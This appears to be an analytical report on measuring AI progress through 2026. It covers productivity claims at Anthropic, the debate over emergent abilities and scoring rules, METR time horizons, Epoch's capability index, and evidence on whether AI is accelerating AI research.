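Because of these problems, METR decided to redesign its study. The options it listed include running shorter and possibly better-paid experiments, giving everyone fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. The clearest measurement of how programmers misjudge their speed still concerns models from the first half of 2025, so it gives little information about how much the agents of late 2026 help.

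### Fourfold or 1.6-fold at Anthropic

The largest productivity claims come from the companies that build the models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of technical staff who had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. On average, they estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. This average was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few enormous answers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the company's researchers had given a median estimate of twofold for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

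Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that outsiders cannot interpret the 4x figure because Anthropic did not publish the question. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, wants to know how much faster employees would have to work without AI to be as useful to the company as they are with it. His best guess was about 1.55 times as fast, but he has no measurement to support it and describes his confidence as low. He also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

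People more naturally ask how long their current work would have taken without AI. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that this question might give a speedup of 3 to 20 times, compared with about 1.6 times for the question Greenblatt prefers. The answers differ because people change what they work on once they have AI, taking on tasks it is good at, including some they would never have done by hand.

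METR (2026) gives an example in the report on its own survey. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week, about four hours, building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. The week's work would then have taken

*0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long*

without AI. The researcher can truthfully report a nearly fourfold gain in speed. But if the website isn't worth much, the week was barely more valuable than before.

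METR's survey, carried out between February and April 2026, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was threefold for speed but between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the wording. The sample is not representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

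The researchers also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated the change. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though the researchers thought "faster" described the change better than "more valuable".

Logs of real work do not yet give a reliable measure of how much time AI saves. METR (2026) used a language model to examine 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven staff, but covered only work for which they had chosen to use the agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and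 puts the true gain substantially lower.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from output instead of opinions. Anthropic had said that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the other half. A standard economic model then gives

*gain in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

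More code does not necessarily mean more progress. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, or people may use it to write things they hardly need. One version of the model gives a gain of about twofold if the new code was 1.83 times as wordy as the old, though the 1.83 figure is based on uncertain data from the 2025 trial. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5-fold, well above Greenblatt's guess and well below the staff's fourfold, but noted that colleagues disagreed. The two outside estimates, Kwa's and Greenblatt's, also have different dates, so part of the gap between them may be real growth.

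Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast, because new ideas also need computing power. Redwood Research uses a rough formula in which better methods account for two-thirds of progress and larger training runs for one-third:

*speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (gain in researchers' productivity)^0.55 + ⅓*

A fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a 1.6-fold gain makes it about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic likewise estimated that the speed of overall progress had less than doubled. So employees could feel that their work had been transformed while the company's models improved only somewhat faster than before.

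Anthropic also later checked some of its staff's impressions. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. Anthropic found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified, which had looked like a discovery by the model.

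## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Counting a language model's right answers ignores how close the wrong ones came, so the count can give a misleading picture of how the model has improved, even when every answer is marked correctly. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much this explains abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Their studies compare models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training, so a sudden rise in their graphs does not correspond to a date.

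Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, mainly weights. They also measure its loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next piece of text a low probability. Average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training data and computation. They can often forecast it well, but scores on particular tasks change less regularly.

### A sharp rise at a certain size

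In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Extrapolating from the small models' flat scores would not have predicted the rise.

One example is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero. On three-digit addition, the share of correct answers rose from 1% at six billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

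Another example is Word in Context, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did not reliably beat chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which has broadly the same design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters but not with 62 billion. The GPT-3 developers' guess was wrong, which supports Wei and colleagues' point about prediction. But there was no PaLM between those two sizes, so the result cannot show how abruptly the ability appeared.

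### How a scoring rule can produce the rise

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sharp rises came from the way researchers scored the answers. An arithmetic test typically gives a point only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has *n* symbols and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. The probabilities multiply:

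*chance that the whole answer is right = p × p × … × p = pⁿ*

A gentler score would count the mistakes:

*expected number of wrong symbols = n × (1 − p)*

The table compares the two scores for an answer of 50 symbols.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Expected wrong symbols | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
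| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

As the model's accuracy per symbol rises from 80% to 90%, it makes half as many mistakes, but its all-or-nothing score stays near zero. A rise from 95% to 99% adds 53 points to that score. On a test of only 100 questions, a model with 90% accuracy per symbol would probably score exactly zero, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

The formula also connects task scores to the loss. If the loss on each symbol is −ln *p*, then

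*chance that the whole answer is right = e^(−n × loss per symbol)*

A smooth fall in the loss therefore produces a score that stays flat for a long time and then climbs.

The addition scores above are much less surprising when the formula is used to convert them to accuracy per digit. If each answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit rose 21 points when the model roughly doubled in size and another 50 points when it grew a further thirteenfold, so it shows no sudden take-off. This check is rough, because some answers have four digits and a mistake in one digit can cause another.

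However, multiplication alone can make a rise only so abrupt. Lifting the all-or-nothing score from 10% to 90% requires the error rate per symbol to fall by a factor of more than 20, almost the same for 50 symbols as for 5,000. A longer answer delays the rise but does not shorten it. If error rates halved every year, the rise would take more than four years. The formula can explain why an ability seems absent and later becomes reliable, but not a change within a single month, unless errors also fell very fast.

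### Rescoring real models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family by asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size under all-or-nothing scoring, but smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many symbols someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

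"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the claimed emergent abilities. The tasks use 39 main scoring rules, but the claimed cases involved only four, and two of those accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

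Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many BIG-Bench tasks had several scores, and that scores from rules other than those two rarely showed a sudden rise. This suggests that the percentage doesn't just reflect BIG-Bench using those two rules far more often than the rest. They also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The sudden rises disappeared.

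In their last test, they set out to create emergent abilities on purpose in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. They got a similar result with networks that recognised handwritten characters when they gave credit only for several correct labels in a row.

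These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a sharp rise, but not that scoring rules caused every published rise. The paper acknowledges that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### When only the whole answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied that people often want exactly what the harsh scoring rule measures. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use.

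Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the sudden appearance of abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once they reach about a metre. The post adds that reasoning usually requires many correct steps in a row, and that people may not know how to divide a task into predictable parts until somebody has solved it. A smooth measure of progress may therefore exist even if nobody can use it to forecast when an ability will appear.

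One can accept Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic and still object to the word "mirage". If only complete answers are useful, a threshold effect can make usefulness rise much more sharply than the quality of each step.

Wei also denied that scoring explains every case. On a task that involves turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve itself bends sharply as models grow. On some tasks, scores that give partial credit also rise suddenly, at the same model size as the all-or-nothing score. The 2022 paper had already reported that the loss on several emergent tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, but its analysis gave no way to predict when the scores would rise. Wei stressed in the reply that nobody had yet shown a reliable way to do so.

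### A threshold in the loss

Model size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear, because a small model with enough good training data can outperform a larger one. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models by their training loss instead of by size.

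Researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems), the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to climb.

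Du and colleagues reanalysed the exam questions with smoother scores, including the Brier score that Schaeffer's group had used, and the threshold remained. They also argued that a better Brier score does not always mean a better model. Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a test has four options and each is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better, but neither has learned anything about the questions. Some of the smooth improvement in Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs could be of this kind.

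This is good evidence that smoother scoring does not remove every threshold. But the scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so Du and colleagues found a change in slope rather than a sudden jump. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into pieces, so other developers cannot use it to predict when the next ability will appear.

### Luck in training

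Most graphs of this kind show a single training run at each size. Runs with the same data and design can still end differently because the starting weights are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so researchers can repeat a run with different seeds to see how much luck matters.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs had mostly been rising gradually.

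Suppose the chance that a training run produces an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size might see three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability requires at least the fourth size. Another researcher using different random seeds might place the threshold at a different size.

The results partly contradict both sides. Zhao and colleagues still found the split when they used a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it. Networks with too few layers never learned to handle the longer numbers, so there was a real minimum size. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph of single runs would have overstated how large a network had to be.

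Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the experiment with real language models was more limited. Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised part of its final layers in 80 different ways, and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When the questions made up a tenth of the training data, the copies again split into two groups. The weaker group scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because those copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The two groups did behave differently, but the difference was much smaller than that between knowing a subject and not knowing it.

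Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the networks. They studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, though at different points in training, and some smaller ones never did. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

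A transformer contains many attention heads, which learn which earlier parts of a text to draw on. Baherwani and colleagues took a copy of the model saved just before the sudden improvement and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from a copy saved just after. This recovered most of the improvement. For this task, the older copy mainly lacked a few attention patterns, including one for looking at the previous symbol and another for copying. The models are tiny by the standards of 2026 and the tasks are simple, so the experiment cannot show that a complex skill such as programming arrives in the same way.

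### The dispute since 2025

Later work has made a general answer look less likely. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Some of the other 28 had noisy scores or no trend, and on others the models got worse, so not all of them count as sudden abilities.

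Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which had set up the questions and models differently. Whether scores rise sharply or smoothly may therefore depend as much on the details of the experiment as on the ability it tests.

In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Two months earlier, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) had concluded that choosing the scoring rule carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence fits this conclusion best, because scoring rules explain the arithmetic cases well but don't explain Du and colleagues' threshold or the split between training runs.

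### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think both sides misuse the word "emergent". In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description of a system that still predicts what the system will do, whether or not anything happens suddenly. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule.

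A sudden change can also happen without emergence. A program with one missing loop may fail every test, then pass them all when a programmer adds the loop. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that test scores alone are not enough to show emergence, and that the evidence has to come from inside a network, where researchers would look for a compact internal model that accounts for its behaviour.

Krakauer and colleagues' best-known example is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, though nobody had described the board to it. The example doesn't involve a growing model or a sudden rise in a score. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the case unproven, because another study described the internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied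 on it was weak. Baherwani and colleagues' experiment comes closer to meeting their standard, because it identifies a few internal patterns and shows that they affect the answer.

They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator is extremely capable but cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. In their view, language models had shown emergent abilities at best. More impressive results alone would not change that conclusion, because it depends on how few ideas a system needs to reach its answers.

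If they are right, a graph of scores cannot establish a difference in kind, whether the scores jump or rise gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that a network's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. In one experiment that Windows on Theory describes, a network's error rate dropped suddenly although the relevant weights had been changing gradually for some time.

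### What someone who sees only finished work notices

A person who asks a model for a long calculation or a working program sees something close to the all-or-nothing score, while a researcher who counts the mistakes in each answer may find that the same models improved steadily over the same period. Both can be right because they are measuring different things.

The gap between them widens with the length of the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the multiplication argument to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it completes at least half the time has

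*number of steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p*

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 690 steps. A benchmark of single steps would record a gain of less than one percentage point and might appear to have levelled off, even though the model could now complete tasks ten times as long.

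Real models' accuracy varies from step to step, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. For an agent, correction can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right and repairs four out of five of its mistakes. That leaves errors in only 1% of its steps, so it completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, compared with 8% without the repairs. Someone who sees only the finished work could not tell whether the agent had become more accurate or better at fixing its mistakes.

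Developers also release models at intervals, so users never see the sizes or stages of training in between. The PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so even a steady improvement across that range would have reached users in large steps. Chris Ashworth, the theatre-software maker, similarly missed the stages in between because he tried coding tools only every so often.

None of these studies examined the agents of November 2025. Most vary a model's size or initial training, whereas developers had also improved those agents through later training and better surrounding software. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can make models with similar amounts of computation perform very differently. The research shows how finished work could change suddenly while underlying progress stayed steady, but only dated measurements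 can establish whether that happened that winter.

It also leaves open how users judge what they see, for example when they decide to trust an agent with a whole task. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no study measuring whether human judgement has cutoffs like those in their scoring rules.

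## What capability measurements show over time

Measurements over time can distinguish a jump from a change of pace if they go back far enough on one scale. Two measures come close to meeting that condition. METR estimates the time horizon from tasks that people have also done. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from results on many benchmarks. Both measures show progress speeding up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, a year before the date most coding-agent enthusiasts give for the break.

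### How the two scales work

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, averages their successful times, gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve of this form:

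*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)*

The number *k* describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When METR first tested GPT-5, it found a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes *k* about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 20% chance of completing a task of about twelve and a half hours. The horizon describes how hard a task is rather than the time an agent spends on it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

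The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. An index of this type assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, related by

*chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))*

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a score of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

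METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These shorter doubling times suggest a change of pace, but some of the shortening came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024.

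### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A line fitted to recent models will often be steeper than a line fitted to all of them, even if the difference is noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight different curves to each of four capability measures and checked which curves best forecast models released after the fit.

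| Measure | What it is based on | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with results back to March 2022 | Strong |
| METR's time horizon | Tasks timed or estimated for human experts, on a logarithmic scale | Strong |
| Mathematics index | Questions ranging from competition problems to research level | Strong |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

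The simplest of the eight curves was a straight line, which means progress at a constant rate. Another had separate, unconnected straight lines for reasoning models and the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, in increasing degree: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

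Any flexible curve can fit old data closely, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured how far the forecasts were from all later results. Then it added one more result, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison. Epoch had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

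They also repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One included only models that set a new record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, partly because a period with many releases can look like a period of rapid progress. They also left out individual results, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether the ranking changed. The main conclusions held in all these tests.

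On the three measures that showed acceleration, separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. Reasoning models started above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast. If ordinary models had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, reasoning models would have started higher and gained 20 to 30 points a year. But several of the upward curves, which include no jump, forecast nearly as well on single measures, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a jump. Epoch could not determine exact rates for individual measures or model families.

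"Reasoning model" is also an imprecise label for the cause. Over the same few months, developers began using more computation for each answer, increased their use of reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch's test cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

WeirdML is the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions, or because the test was too weak to detect a change, as the index had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch also cautions that the three positive results are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. That fits Karpathy's rule about verification, and progress elsewhere may not have accelerated at all.

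### The record to November 2026

By spring the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

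*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models can complete, known as their time horizon, was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. This is not a new acceleration, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January figures of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The individual results roughly fit this rate. The leading horizon was about five hours in November 2025, and it reached a working week, about eight times as long, after about three doublings in less than a year.

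Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. In the other, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result. Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that nobody can check automatically, while the steep trend so far has been in the parts that can be checked that way.

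Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. METR-style horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from ECI scores, were 33 times as long as the same models' horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as their horizon in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison is rough because it sets extrapolations against work that was not designed as a test, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even so, it is a reason not to read a horizon of "a working week" as a week of any employee's work.

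Epoch gives Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of November 2026, a score of 174 on the ECI. Between the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the index rose 20 points in just under 14 months, or nearly 18 points a year. Extending that trend 15 months past GPT-5, to November 2026, gives a little over 172, so Fable 5.2 was about a month ahead of it. Two models are a crude basis for a trend, and a line through other models would have a somewhat different slope. But if the whole field had doubled its pace in late 2025, the leading score should have been well above 174 by November 2026.

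### Faster at Anthropic, steady at Google

The best evidence for a recent change of pace comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

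The published part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

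Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR saw the redacted evidence and still described its uncertainty as high.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably influenced its beginning in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help that would take. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. If training runs grow no faster than before, better methods must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes experiments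 as well as researchers, and if the two matter equally, then

*speed-up of researchers' work = (speed-up in finding better methods)²*

Cotra gets four to nine times after allowing for some uncertainty about the first figure. She raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. The figure is about twelve according to informal reports from Anthropic staff. By Redwood Research's formula, a doubling would need about a fivefold gain. All these figures are well above the 1.6-fold gain that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had estimated for April, so either AI became much more useful to researchers in half a year or it explains less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

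In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds METR's result unsurprising and stresses that METR identified no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But a year of results from one company is a short record for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's contribution to building its successors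 as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. AI could help substantially without speeding up progress if it only made up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

The companies use different indexes, so their slopes are not directly comparable. Still, the other company's record is steady, so Anthropic's acceleration is hard to attribute to a field-wide change in late 2025.

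### From under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest rise of the year was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts an agent into small game-like environments without instructions, and the agent must work out the rules and the goal. At launch, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's posts on the two models.

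ARC Prize also verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra when the model ran in software adapted for OpenAI's systems. The change of setup raised the model's score by almost 30 points, more than three times the difference between the two companies' models on the standard setup. Someone who used Astra in both setups might well think a new model had come out.

A rise of nearly 80 points in eight months shows that progress had not stalled. It cannot establish a jump, because there are no results from before March to show the earlier trend. Models can also improve while their scores stay near zero, as happens in arithmetic when only fully correct answers count. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, has a longer record. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, but two results eighteen months apart cannot show whether scores rose smoothly.

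### Impressions and trend, release by release

For a quantity that doubles regularly, the AI Impacts yardstick for jumps becomes

*time ahead of trend = (doubling time × number of doublings since the earlier model) − time elapsed*

The table applies it to three models, using METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023. The first two rows use estimates from January 2026. The third uses rounded figures from March, after METR corrected a statistical mistake.

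| Model | Earlier model | Rise in 50% time horizon | Position against trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 2 h 1 min to 3 h 34 min | On trend, within a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min to 5 h 20 min | About one month behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 h to about 12 h | About three months ahead |

GPT-5 disappointed many people, but mostly by comparison with what they had expected. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, users compared METR's first results with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. One said the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Another said GPT-5 scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, while the scenario had 85% by the end of that month. These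 were fair criticisms of the forecast, but they weren't evidence of a slowdown, because GPT-5 was almost exactly on the existing trend. METR's original tasks gave it 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 for o3, which put it two or three weeks behind that trend.

People saw GPT-5 as a failure and Opus 4.5 as a leap, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was unremarkable. Whether it was ahead of or behind the trend depends on the tasks used. METR's older set gives a horizon of 289 minutes, against 138 for GPT-5, and a slower trend, which together put Opus 4.5 about two months ahead. The confidence interval on the newer estimate runs from just under three hours to just over twelve, so there could have been a modest jump that the estimate doesn't show. But the measurements rule out the contrast people felt between the two releases, because the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.8 with GPT-5 and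 1.5 with Opus 4.5.

The better candidate for a jump came in February, when Opus 4.6's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so by the same arithmetic it could have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Todd found that Opus 4.6 was on the trend or slightly below it at 80% reliability.

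Mythos Preview followed in April. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three months counting to a likely full release. Outsiders estimated its score on Epoch's index at about 161, which is roughly on trend. The straight line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet through GPT-5 gives almost 162 for that month, and Todd heard that the 161 estimate was slightly too high.

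A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that these two seemingly conflicting measurements share the same data. The outside estimate converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale so that people could compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which models Mythos is compared with. Anthropic's models had lagged behind the leaders on the ECI, so a model that caught up would be a leap over Anthropic's earlier models but an ordinary advance relative to the field.

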